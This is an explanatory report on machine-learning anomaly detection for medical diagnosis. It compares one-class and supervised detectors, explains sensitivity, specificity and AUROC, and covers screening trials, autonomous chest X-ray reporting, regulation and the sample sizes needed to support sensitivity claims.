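# Sensitivity and robustness in machine-learning anomaly detection for medical diagnosis: supervised and unsupervised methods compared

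## What anomaly detection means in diagnosis and how its errors are counted

Anomaly detection in medical diagnosis uses a computer model to find scans or physiological recordings that differ from what is normal in healthy people. The model gives each case a score, and software flags the cases with high scores for a doctor to look at. A clinic needs the model to flag most of the people who are ill (sensitivity) and to keep doing so when the scanner, the hospital or the mix of patients changes (robustness). Researchers usually build these models either from labelled examples of both health and disease or from healthy examples alone.

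Han, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Application of an Anomaly Detection Model to Screen for Ocular Diseases*, trained a neural network on 51,481 photographs of healthy retinas, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. The network compresses each photograph and then reconstructs it. A photograph's score combines the difference between the original and the reconstruction with the difference between compressed descriptions of the two. The network should reconstruct a retina with bleeding or deposits poorly, and so give it a high score, because it was trained only on healthy ones. The team flagged every photograph that scored above 0.002874. In a test on 13,074 abnormal and 12,870 normal photographs, this threshold flagged 82.69% of the abnormal ones and correctly passed 82.63% of the normal ones.

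A detector gives each case an anomaly score and flags every case that scores above a threshold. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines both through probability. Let p⁺(x) be the probability density of the image or recording x among healthy people. An anomaly is any x for which p⁺(x) ≤ τ, for some small number τ. Nobody knows p⁺ for retinal images, so a detector estimates it, or something that ranks cases in the same order, and reverses the order so that less probable cases score higher. One such score is s(x) = −log p(x), where p is the estimated density.

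In *MedIAnomaly*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say an ideal detector would score every normal sample lower than every abnormal one. Real detectors fall short because, as Ruff and colleagues note of biomedical data, healthy people often differ from one another at least as much as they differ from patients. The scores of healthy and diseased cases therefore overlap, and any threshold placed in the overlap produces both misses (diseased cases that score below it) and false alarms (healthy cases that score above it). Lowering the threshold catches some of the missed cases but also causes more false alarms.

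Most of the research uses a few types of data. A retinal photograph is a colour picture of the back of the eye. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected light to show the layers of the retina in cross-section. *Learning Pathology-Sensitive Representations for Unsupervised Retinal OCT Anomaly Detection* (Haghighi, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) reports about 30 million OCT scans a year. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet and radio waves to picture soft tissue in slices. Much of the early work used MRI, and 15 of the 39 application papers reviewed in *Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* (Tschuchnig and Gadermayr, 2021) dealt with MRI of the brain. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp, sometimes for weeks, and doctors search it for epileptic seizures. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity from electrodes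 on the skin and shows rhythm disturbances.

### Kinds of training, and the trouble with "unsupervised"

A supervised detector learns from cases labelled healthy or diseased. Ruff and colleagues point out that this would be ordinary classification if the diseased examples covered everything that can go wrong. The examples seldom do, because anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly. It therefore matters whether a disease is seen, meaning it was among the labelled training cases, or unseen.

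A one-class detector learns from healthy cases only, like the retinal model of Han and colleagues.

A fully unsupervised detector trains on an unlabelled mixture of healthy and diseased cases and relies on most of them being healthy. Ruff and colleagues write the mixture as (1 − η)P⁺ + ηP⁻, where P⁺ is the distribution of normal cases, P⁻ that of anomalies, and η the share of anomalies. As η grows, the model becomes more likely to treat disease as normal. This is a concern in medicine, where an archive may consist largely of people with disease.

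In this report, a semi-supervised detector learns from healthy cases and unlabelled ones. *BenchReAD* (Lian, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of methods on eye images, uses the term the same way.

Medical papers usually call one-class detectors "unsupervised". Han and colleagues do this, as do Haghighi and colleagues. *MedSAD-CLIP* (2026), a paper on a supervised method, also describes unsupervised methods as those trained only on normal samples. But choosing only healthy cases is a form of labelling. Haghighi and colleagues could train on 48,286 normal OCT scans because the dataset's makers had already sorted normal scans from diseased ones. Lian and colleagues likewise write that one-class methods "implicitly use" the labels of normal images.

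Detectors described as "unsupervised" can also differ in how much labelled disease is used after training. Han and colleagues and Haghighi and colleagues both use the term. Han and colleagues didn't train their network on labelled disease, but they chose the model's settings by its performance on 12,870 normal and 13,074 abnormal photographs. Haghighi and colleagues were stricter. They chose their final model and its threshold using normal scans and artificially distorted copies of them, and kept real disease for the test.

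Reviewers have tried to standardise these terms but disagree about how. Tschuchnig and Gadermayr want "semi-supervised" for healthy-only training and "unsupervised" for training with no labels. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey of a related problem, also calls healthy-only training semi-supervised. Ruff and colleagues call that usage "confusing terminology". They argue that a training set known to be entirely normal is rare in practice, so healthy-only training amounts to unsupervised training with less contamination by anomalies. They keep "semi-supervised" for a mix of unlabelled cases and a few labelled ones, which may include labelled anomalies. Their argument fits fraud or network traffic better than medicine, where a doctor has often looked at the scans and judged them healthy. From here on, "one-class detector" means a detector trained only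 on healthy cases, whatever its developers call it, and "fully unsupervised" means trained with no labels of any kind.

### Counting hits and misses

The usual measures all come from a table of four counts. The table below restates Han and colleagues' result for 1,000 diseased and 1,000 healthy photographs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 diseased | 827 (true positives) | 173 (false negatives, or misses) |
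| 1,000 healthy | 174 (false positives, or false alarms) | 826 (true negatives) |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers often call recall, is the share of diseased cases that the detector flags (827 of 1,000, or 82.7%). Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag (826 of 1,000, or 82.6%). Precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are diseased (827 of 1,001, or 82.6%). As Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, sensitivity and specificity start from whether the patient is ill, which nobody knows at the time, while precision starts from the flag, which the doctor has. Precision also depends on the share of people tested who are ill, so it would be far lower where the disease is rare.

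Sensitivity and specificity are nearly equal here because of how the team chose the threshold. They took the value with the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) and report that maximum on the test photographs themselves, so both percentages are slightly optimistic. The index also gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, which Van Calster and colleagues say is almost never right in medicine. In their example, a model estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10% risk, the model flagged 414 of 434 malignant tumours and 164 of 460 benign ones. Its sensitivity was 95.4% and its specificity 64.3%, a trade-off many surgeons would accept.

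Measures that depend on the threshold reflect the threshold as much as the detector, so researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy cases flagged (1 − specificity) as the threshold varies. The area equals the chance that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The retinal model reached an AUROC of 0.896.

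That single number omits information a clinic needs. Two detectors, A and B, could both produce the table above at their middle threshold and differ only at a stricter threshold and a laxer one.

| Threshold | Healthy flagged, of 1,000 | Specificity | Diseased flagged by A, of 1,000 | Diseased flagged by B, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 95% | 750 | 600 |
| Middle | 174 | 82.6% | 827 | 827 |
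| Lax | 500 | 50% | 956 | 987 |

The thresholds divide the scores into four bands. The AUROC is the share of all pairs of one diseased and one healthy case in which the diseased case lies in the higher band, with ties counted as half, and it is 0.896 for both A and B. Yet a screening service that can tolerate false alarms in only 5% of healthy people would miss 250 of every 1,000 diseased people with A and 400 with B. At the lax threshold, A misses more than B, 44 compared with 13.

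He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis*, describe two ECG measures for telling where in the heart an abnormal rhythm starts. Both have an area under the ROC curve of 0.74, but one is better at low false-positive rates and the other at high ones. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, a study of CT scans of the bowel, criticises the area for a similar reason, that it averages sensitivity over a range of specificities, most of which never occur in clinical practice.

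There is less agreement on the remedy. He et al. recommend reporting only the area under the relevant part of the ROC curve. Van Calster et al. reject this because the lowest tolerable specificity depends on the sensitivity achieved and on how common the disease is. They would keep the full AUROC as a measure of ranking and add a separate measure of clinical benefit. They are right in principle, but a service with a fixed number of eye doctors can handle only so many false alarms, so sensitivity at a stated specificity is more useful to it.

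### A flag, a marked area, an alarm in time

Besides giving each photograph one score, many detectors score every pixel and mark the area that looks abnormal, which shows a doctor where to look. The usual measure of how well this area overlaps the one an expert marked is Dice, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If the counts in the first table were pixels, the expert would have marked 1,000, the detector 1,001 and both of them 827, for a Dice of 2 × 827 / 2,001, or 0.83. True negatives do not enter the formula, so a large healthy background cannot inflate the result. Applied to whole cases, the same formula gives the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision.

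A detector can be good at flagging abnormal scans but poor at marking where the abnormality is. Haghighi and colleagues' best model reached an AUROC of 0.921 at telling diseased OCT scans from normal ones, but its marked areas had a Dice of only 0.242 against expert outlines of retinal fluid and detachment. Part of the gap may come from the data, since the outlined scans came from another dataset and from three makes of scanner, only one of which was used for the training scans. Even so, the model's flag on a scan is weak evidence that its marked area covers the lesion.

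Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) show in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* that a one-pixel difference barely changes Dice for a large structure but changes it a great deal for a small one. For example, missing one pixel of a four-pixel lesion cuts Dice from 1 to 0.86. Counting pixels can also hide missed lesions. In one of their examples, pixel-level sensitivity is nearly perfect although the algorithm misses some lesions entirely, because the lesions it finds contain almost all the lesion pixels.

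Detectors for continuous recordings such as EEG must raise alarms at particular times, and their errors can also be counted in different units. *SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing seizure detectors, describes two ways to count. Sample-based scoring compares the detector with the expert second by second. Event-based scoring checks whether an alarm overlapped each seizure. Suppose a patient has one seizure of five minutes and four of 15 seconds, and the detector finds only the long one. Its sensitivity is 300 of 360 seconds, or 83%, by sample, and one seizure in five, or 20%, by event. Dan and colleagues recommend reporting both figures, but a doctor needs the event count to know how many seizures the detector missed.

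Event counting needs rules because even experts find it hard to say exactly when a seizure starts and stops. Under the SzCORE rules, any overlap with the seizure counts as a detection, with a margin of 30 seconds before the marked start and 60 seconds after the marked end. The rules also merge events less than 90 seconds apart and split events longer than five minutes.

When events are scored, the true-negative cell of the table is empty because a night without seizures has no definite number of separate non-seizures to count. *EEGAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on EEG analysis, therefore defines no true negatives in its event scoring. Specificity can't be calculated without them, so the false-alarm rate is used instead, which is the number of false alarms divided by the length of the recording. If the 174 false alarms in the first table had come from 100 days of EEG, the rate would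 be 1.74 per day.

Even with identical rules, the order of the calculations can change the result. *RobustSeiz* (2026), a framework for checking how seizure detectors cope with noise and changed recording conditions, adds up the counts over a whole set of recordings before calculating any ratio. The public SzCORE challenge calculates results for each patient and then averages them. If a detector finds 81 of one patient's 90 seizures and misses another patient's only seizure, pooling gives a sensitivity of 89% and averaging gives 45%.

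A correct alarm can still come too late to help, so *RobustSeiz* also reports the delay from the seizure start marked by the expert to the start of the earliest matching alarm. Doctors treat a convulsive seizure that has lasted five minutes as an emergency, and a late alarm leaves less time for treatment even though it still counts as a detection.

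## How much sensitivity and robustness diagnosis requires

Where to put the threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and a short calculation turns that judgement into a number. Let p be the probability that a person is ill, given their scan. Let C_FN be the harm of leaving an ill person unflagged and C_FP the harm of flagging a healthy one, each measured against the right decision for that person. Flagging does harm only if the person is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Not flagging does harm only if the person is ill, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

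p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the risk threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), so the software should flag anyone whose risk is above 1%. Conversely, surgeons who use the 10% threshold in Van Calster and colleagues' ovarian example are implicitly treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

Nobody can measure this ratio exactly, and it depends on what happens after a flag. A second look at a scan takes a radiologist a few minutes, while a biopsy wounds the patient and may cause weeks of worry. The appropriate threshold for the same disease can therefore differ between steps of a patient's care.

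Converting an anomaly score into a probability of disease requires knowing how common the disease is. Let π be the share of tested people who are ill, and let r be how many times as common a given score is among ill people as among healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person with that score is ill are r × π / (1 − π). If C_FP is the harm of a false alarm and C_FN the harm of a miss, the software should flag the person when r is greater than (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π. When a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm and 60 in every 10,000 people tested are ill, r must exceed 1.67. In a clinic where one patient in ten is ill, r need only exceed 0.09, so the software should flag even a score that is ten times as common among healthy people as among ill ones. A one-class detector is trained without data from ill people, so it can't estimate r, and its developers have to choose a threshold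 by other means.

### Rare disease and precision

If a screening programme tests 10,000 people, 60 of whom are ill, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity finds 54 of the 60 and misses six. It also flags 10% of the 9,940 healthy people, giving 994 false alarms. Only 54 of the 1,048 flagged people are ill, a precision of about 5%. The table compares this detector with four others and adds up the harm, counting a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 99. Fractions in the table are averages.

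| Detector | Ill people found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 0 | 60 | 0 | – | 5,940 |
| Flags everybody | 60 | 0 | 9,940 | 0.6% | 9,940 |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 90% | 54 | 6 | 994 | 5.2% | 1,588 |
| Sensitivity 99%, specificity 90% | 59.4 | 0.6 | 994 | 5.6% | 1,053 |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 99% | 54 | 6 | 99.4 | 35.2% | 693 |

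High sensitivity alone is easy to achieve. A program that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100%, but it is the worst detector in the table. The detector with 99% specificity does less harm than the one with 99% sensitivity, even though a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm. There are 166 healthy people for every ill one, so a small change in specificity affects far more people than an equal change in sensitivity.

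The same calculation applies to real programmes. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of AI that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. One covered 1.3 million X-rays from visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates, about 1.5% of them abnormal. According to the reviewers' reconstructed counts, the software found 18,883 abnormal X-rays and missed 749, a sensitivity of 96.2%. It also flagged 354,308 normal X-rays, a specificity of 72.5%, so about one flag in 20 was correct.

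### Screening, and the MASAI trial

Breast screening shows what balance doctors accept in practice. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this reduced reading work by 44%.

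The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. There were 82 in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the other group (1.76 per 1,000), a rate ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial's protocol required the AI group to be no more than 20% worse, and the upper end of the interval is just inside that limit. This is good evidence that AI support did not let many more cancers through. The difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance (p = 0.41), so it is weak evidence that AI support prevents interval cancers.

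Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found. Working back from the published figures, screening found roughly 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, which matches the 29% increase that Lund University reports. Adding the interval cancers gives about 420 known cancers against 355, although two randomly formed groups of equal size should contain about the same number of women with cancer. Chance may explain part of the gap, and the rest would be cancers that AI-supported reading found but that would not have become apparent within two years. Some of those women gained an earlier diagnosis, and others may have had tumours that would never have harmed them, but both kinds of detection raise the measured sensitivity.

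By the same calculation, about a quarter of the women recalled after ordinary double reading had cancer, as did about three in ten of those recalled after AI-supported reading. Screening services get that precision by keeping specificity very high, and accept that experienced radiologists miss about a quarter of the cancers that are found within two years.

The software could be less sensitive than the whole programme because a mammogram with a low score was still read by one reader instead of two. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study of mammograms, the version that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. If the software had worked alone, the women with the other 12.9% would have been sent home with a normal result.

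### Ordering the reading queue

Some software only changes the order in which radiologists read scans. An abnormal scan that it misses waits its ordinary turn, and a false alarm delays the other scans a little, so both errors do less harm than in screening. The benefit can also be small. *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, from the University College London Hospitals Biomedical Research Centre, describes the largest randomised trial of the idea, LungIMPACT, which covered 93,326 chest X-rays at five English hospital trusts. The median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median time from X-ray to a diagnosis of lung cancer was 44 days with AI ordering and 46 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

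Better sensitivity would have made little difference, because the delay came after the report. National guidance says a patient with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT scan within 72 hours, and only 477 scans in the trial met that standard. In 53 of the 558 patients with lung cancer, the AI flagged the X-ray but the radiologist reported no abnormality. Those patients waited a median of 106 days for their diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both found an abnormality. Moving their X-rays up the queue did not help, because the next step still depended on the radiologist's report. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis* quotes the trial team's advice that hospitals should not use AI to order the worklist in this setting.

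### Reporting normal X-rays without a radiologist

Sensitivity and robustness must be much higher when software issues a normal report and no doctor looks at the scan, because a missed abnormality then goes unnoticed at least until the patient returns with worse symptoms.

Danish researchers led by the radiologist Louis Plesner studied 1,961 patients from four hospitals to find out how high the threshold for safety has to be, according to the Radiological Society of North America's release *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024). They adapted a commercial product to give each chest X-ray a single probability of being abnormal. At 99.9% sensitivity, the software correctly cleared 24.5% of the normal X-rays, compared with 47.1% at 99.0% and 52.7% at 98.0%. Normal X-rays made up 37% of the total, so these settings would have reduced the radiologists' reading by between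 9% and 20%.

The hospital's own reports had a sensitivity of 87.2%. When the researchers set the software to the same sensitivity, it missed as many cases but made twice as many critical misses, 2.2% of cases against 1.1%. The software needed a sensitivity of about 95% to bring its critical misses down to the radiologists' level. Plesner attributes this to radiologists knowing why the patient came in, information the software lacks. In the cost rule, C_FN differs from one miss to the next, and radiologists tend to avoid the misses where it is high. Matching a radiologist's sensitivity is therefore too low a standard for software that works alone.

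Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) later ran a larger test in Britain, described in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*. For a year, a commercial model ran at five hospital sites as a silent trial, meaning that the software scored patients' X-rays but nobody acted on the results. Across 63,083 X-rays, its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity 35%. The model called 12,422 X-rays normal, but a program that turned radiologists' written reports into labels had marked roughly 750 of them as abnormal. After setting aside 412 errors by that program, expert reviewers found 31 clinically significant misses.

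Storey and colleagues report this as a miss rate of 0.05%, or 31 of all 63,083 X-rays, but most of those X-rays would have gone to a radiologist anyway. For a patient whose X-ray the software clears, the relevant rate is 31 of the 12,422 cleared X-rays, or one in 400. That may still compare well with human reading, but it is five times the published rate. The model also flagged 80% of all X-rays, a setting that would be useless for ordering a queue because four-fifths of the X-rays would move to the front.

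Even the share of cleared scans that turn out to be abnormal can mislead, because it depends on how many of the patients were ill. The rows below use the counts that Vasilev and colleagues extracted or reconstructed for four of their studies.

| Setting | X-rays | Sensitivity | Specificity | Abnormal among cleared X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population, India | 1,012,851 | 66.7% | 100.0% | 1 in 1,000 |
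| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 96.2% | 72.5% | 1 in 1,250 |
| One general hospital, Singapore | 20,944 | 97.6% | 69.1% | 1 in 20 |
| Several hospitals, Denmark | 1,529 | 99.1% | 28.0% | 1 in 13 |

The Indian system missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, yet 99.9% of the X-rays it cleared were normal, because almost everyone was healthy. The Danish system missed fewer than one in a hundred abnormal X-rays, but most of its patients were ill, so it has the worst figure in the last column.

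Vasilev and colleagues pool all 11 studies into a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 94.8%, and conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use. The confidence interval for specificity runs from 53.0% to 99.7%, which is too wide to plan a service around. One of the two strongest results comes from their own earlier study, in which the software made no false alarms among 315,201 normal X-rays. That study also counted 45% of a general screening population as abnormal, while the review's introduction gives the usual range as 1% to 20%. The team's definition of an abnormal X-ray probably explains much of the perfect specificity.

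Definitions are a problem throughout this research. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray, and that an X-ray normal for an old patient with chronic lung disease may not be normal for a young one. They add that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks normal. Autonomous reporting is still theoretical in the United Kingdom, because radiation rules require a human to sign every report.

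The European Union allows software to report some normal scans without a radiologist. According to Nash and colleagues, the company Oxipit obtained the first CE mark (the EU's approval for sale) for software that does this with chest X-rays. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that Vara, a Berlin company, obtained one for mammograms in 2026. By Vara's figure, around 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so the software could save radiologists a lot of reading. Vara's main study, PRAIM, covered 463,094 women and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI against 5.7 without. But radiologists read the mammograms in PRAIM and chose for themselves when to use the AI, so the study does not measure how many cancers the software misses when no radiologist looks.

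### Confirming a diagnosis

A test that decides on surgery or a toxic drug should put specificity ahead of sensitivity. If treating a healthy person is as bad as failing to treat an ill one, the cost rule sets the threshold for treatment at a 50% probability of disease, and if it is four times as bad, at 80%. Few detectors can reach such probabilities when the disease is rare, so doctors test in stages. Suppose all 1,048 people flagged in the screening example take a second test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. On average it flags 48.6 of the 54 ill people and 9.9 of the 994 healthy ones, which raises precision from 5% to 83%, but the two tests together find only 81% of the people who are ill. This calculation assumes that the tests make errors independently. A second program that reads the same scan would tend to make the same mistakes, which is one reason doctors confirm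 with a different kind of test, such as a biopsy.

For continuous monitoring, such as EEG for seizures, hospitals limit the number of false alarms per day, because staff stop responding to a device that sounds too often.

### Robustness at a fixed threshold

Each of these figures applies to one threshold in one group of patients. A detector is robust if its sensitivity and specificity stay about the same at that threshold when the scanner, the hospital or the patients change. The threshold matters because sensitivity or specificity at that threshold can drop even when AUROC stays the same.

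Suppose the scores of healthy people follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of ill people follow the same curve with mean 2.56. A threshold of 1.28 then gives a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the AUROC is 0.965. If a new scanner lowers every score by 0.5, the AUROC stays at 0.965 because the order of the cases is unchanged. At the same threshold, however, sensitivity falls to 78%, and the screening programme misses 13 of its 60 ill people instead of six. If the scanner raises every score by 0.5, specificity falls to 78% and false alarms rise from 994 to about 2,160.

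Google's mammography software had a problem of this kind in British screening. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), researchers first ran the software on 115,973 stored mammograms from five screening services. Its sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2%. The researchers then connected it to live systems at 12 sites, without letting it affect care. Despite the good results on stored mammograms, the new data differed enough that they had to reset the threshold.

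These sensitivities are lower than the 73.8% in MASAI, but the two studies count misses differently. The British study followed women for 39 months and MASAI for two years, and a longer follow-up gives more cancers time to appear and count as missed. The British comparison also used a single reader. Checking whether sensitivity holds from one hospital to another requires both hospitals to define a miss in the same way.

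Software updates can also shift the scores. In the comparison of versions mentioned above, 87.1% of screen-detected cancers received the top score in the older version and 93.5% in the newer one. Despite this improvement, a service that kept its rule of sending top scores to two radiologists would be running a different test after the update.

### What regulators ask

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that prioritises scans under section 892.2080 of its device regulations. The software may alert a specialist to an urgent scan but may not remove any scan from the reading queue, and ordinary reading remains the default for every patient. Manufacturers must show that the triage is effective and test enough cases from important patient groups and types of imaging equipment to give a confidence interval for each, but the rule sets no minimum sensitivity.

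In individual clearances, manufacturers have commonly aimed to show that the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity are both above 80%. Viz.ai's stroke software, the first product in the category in 2018, had a sensitivity of about 88% and a specificity of about 90%. That is adequate for an alert that supplements normal reading but far too low for software that clears scans on its own. Other companies emphasise the AUROC. AuntMinnie's *CureMetrix wins FDA nod for mammo AI triage software* gives a figure of 0.95 for a product that sorts mammograms, but the AUROC doesn't measure how many cancers the product misses at the setting a hospital would use. Lunit's more recently cleared product offers three thresholds with different balances of sensitivity and specificity, according to AuntMinnie's *Lunit gets FDA nod for next-gen 3D mammography AI algorithm* (2026).

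Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring robustness in the sense used here. It requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", to perform consistently throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Manufacturers must declare the accuracy of their systems in the instructions for use. The article gives no figures and leaves the appropriate level to be settled by technical standards and the manufacturer's own justification.

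Those standards are late, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the delay as a reason for amending the Act. The duties on high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Until then the Medical Device Regulation governs such software. This may change again, because the European Commission has proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The European Parliament is due to vote on the reform of those rules in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026).

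### How many diseased cases a claim needs

A manufacturer who claims a sensitivity of at least 99% needs more cases than most studies have. If the true sensitivity is exactly 99%, the chance that the detector finds all n diseased cases is 0.99^n. This is 37% for 100 cases, so a perfect score on that many is unremarkable. The chance drops below 5% at 299 cases, so a test with no misses in about 300 diseased cases supports the claim with 95% confidence. If the detector misses one case, the required number rises to 473, and if it misses two, to 628. Supporting a claim of 90% takes only 29 cases without a miss, and a claim of 99.9% takes about 3,000.

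In a British study in Vasilev and colleagues' review, the software found 497 of 500 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.4%. A detector with a true sensitivity of 99% would do at least that well about one time in four, so even this result doesn't rule out a true sensitivity below 99%.

A screening programme has to test many people to find enough cases of disease to measure sensitivity. If 60 people in every 10,000 are ill, finding 299 cases means testing about 50,000 people. MASAI included more than 100,000 women, and its estimate of the sensitivity of AI-supported reading was still uncertain by about four percentage points either way.

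The labels also have to be nearly perfect. If three of the 300 "diseased" cases are really healthy, a flawless detector will appear to miss three. Storey and colleagues' 412 labelling errors suggest this is a practical concern, at least when a program extracts the labels from written reports.

Showing 99% sensitivity in a subgroup takes 299 cases from that subgroup. A large total may include only a few dozen patients from a particular age group or scanner, and a detector could miss many of them without much effect on its average sensitivity. A screening programme would need about 200,000 people to show 99% sensitivity separately for four makes of scanner. The requirement also applies to each disease. One-class detectors are appealing because they might flag any abnormality, including ones nobody thought to label, but a developer can show 99% sensitivity only for diseases with hundreds of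 labelled cases.

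## Why labelled cases of disease make a detector more sensitive

Developers need labelled cases of disease to measure a detector's sensitivity. A detector that also learns from such cases usually becomes more sensitive. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 that, for a given false-positive rate, the most sensitive test compares how probable the data are with the disease and without it. Labelled cases help the detector estimate the first of these probabilities.

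### The most sensitive ranking

Suppose a clinic accepts false alarms in 5% of healthy people, which fixes specificity at 95%. Under the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the software catches the most ill people if it ranks cases by the likelihood ratio

r(x) = p(x | disease) / p(x | healthy)

and flags from the top of the ranking until it has used up the 5%. Here x stands for everything measured about a case, and r is the same quantity as in the cost rule above.

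The proof works like spending a budget. Flagging every case with a given x costs false alarms in proportion to p(x | healthy) and gains detections in proportion to p(x | disease). The best use of a fixed budget is to buy the most detections per false alarm first. Suppose a scan can show one of four findings:

| Finding | Share of healthy people | Share of ill people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1% | 0.5 |
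| B | 3% | 2% | 0.7 |
| C | 5% | 60% | 12 |
| D | 90% | 37% | 0.4 |

A one-class detector has only the column for healthy people, so it flags the rarest findings, A and B, which could be harmless variations in anatomy. It catches 3% of the ill. A detector that uses the ratio flags C and catches 60%, with the same number of false alarms.

A supervised detector usually estimates the ratio indirectly, by learning to output the probability q that a case belongs to the diseased group. If half of its training cases were diseased, r = q / (1 − q), so an output of 0.9 means a ratio of 9. A different mix of training cases multiplies every ratio by the same constant, so the ranking of cases stays the same. Developers can therefore train on a much higher proportion of diseased cases than a clinic sees, though they have to choose a new threshold afterwards.

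A one-class detector ranks cases by 1 / p(x | healthy), which gives the same order as the ratio p(x | disease) / p(x | healthy) if p(x | disease) is the same for every x. *Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs* (2009) shows that flagging low-density cases is optimal when anomalies are spread evenly over the space of measurements. Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, likewise treat healthy-only training as the special case of the ratio test in which the density of anomalies is constant. The two orders can also agree in other cases, for instance when a disease makes a single bell-curved measurement vary more without changing its average. A one-class detector still relies on an assumption about disease, and an even spread is implausible because a disease such as pneumonia clouds part of a lung rather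 than producing every possible arrangement of pixels equally often.

The lemma applies to one fully specified disease at a time. When a detector must detect many possible diseases, there is generally no single ranking that is best for all of them. *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020) makes the same point about physicists' searches for unknown particles. Every detector gives up sensitivity to some diseases to gain it for others, even if its developers never thought about disease at all.

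### "Improbable" depends on the scale

A further problem with using the healthy density alone is that re-expressing the measurements changes the density, even if the new numbers carry the same information (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020, *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*).

If the logarithm of a blood marker follows a standard normal distribution in healthy people, the choice of scale determines whether a patient with a value of 0.1 or one with a value of 4 looks more abnormal. On the logarithmic scale, the density is 0.028 at 0.1 and 0.153 at 4, so the patient with 0.1 looks more abnormal by a factor of five. On the original scale, the densities are 0.28 and 0.038, so the patient with 4 looks more abnormal by a factor of seven. The ranking reverses because the logarithm spreads out low values, which lowers their density, and squeezes high values together, which raises theirs.

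If z is a rescaled version of x, then p(z) = p(x) / |dz/dx|. Le Lan and Dinh prove that for almost any smooth positive score, some continuous and reversible rescaling makes the density equal to that score. So even knowing the healthy density exactly doesn't determine which cases are anomalies. The likelihood ratio doesn't change under rescaling, because the factor |dz/dx| appears in both densities and cancels.

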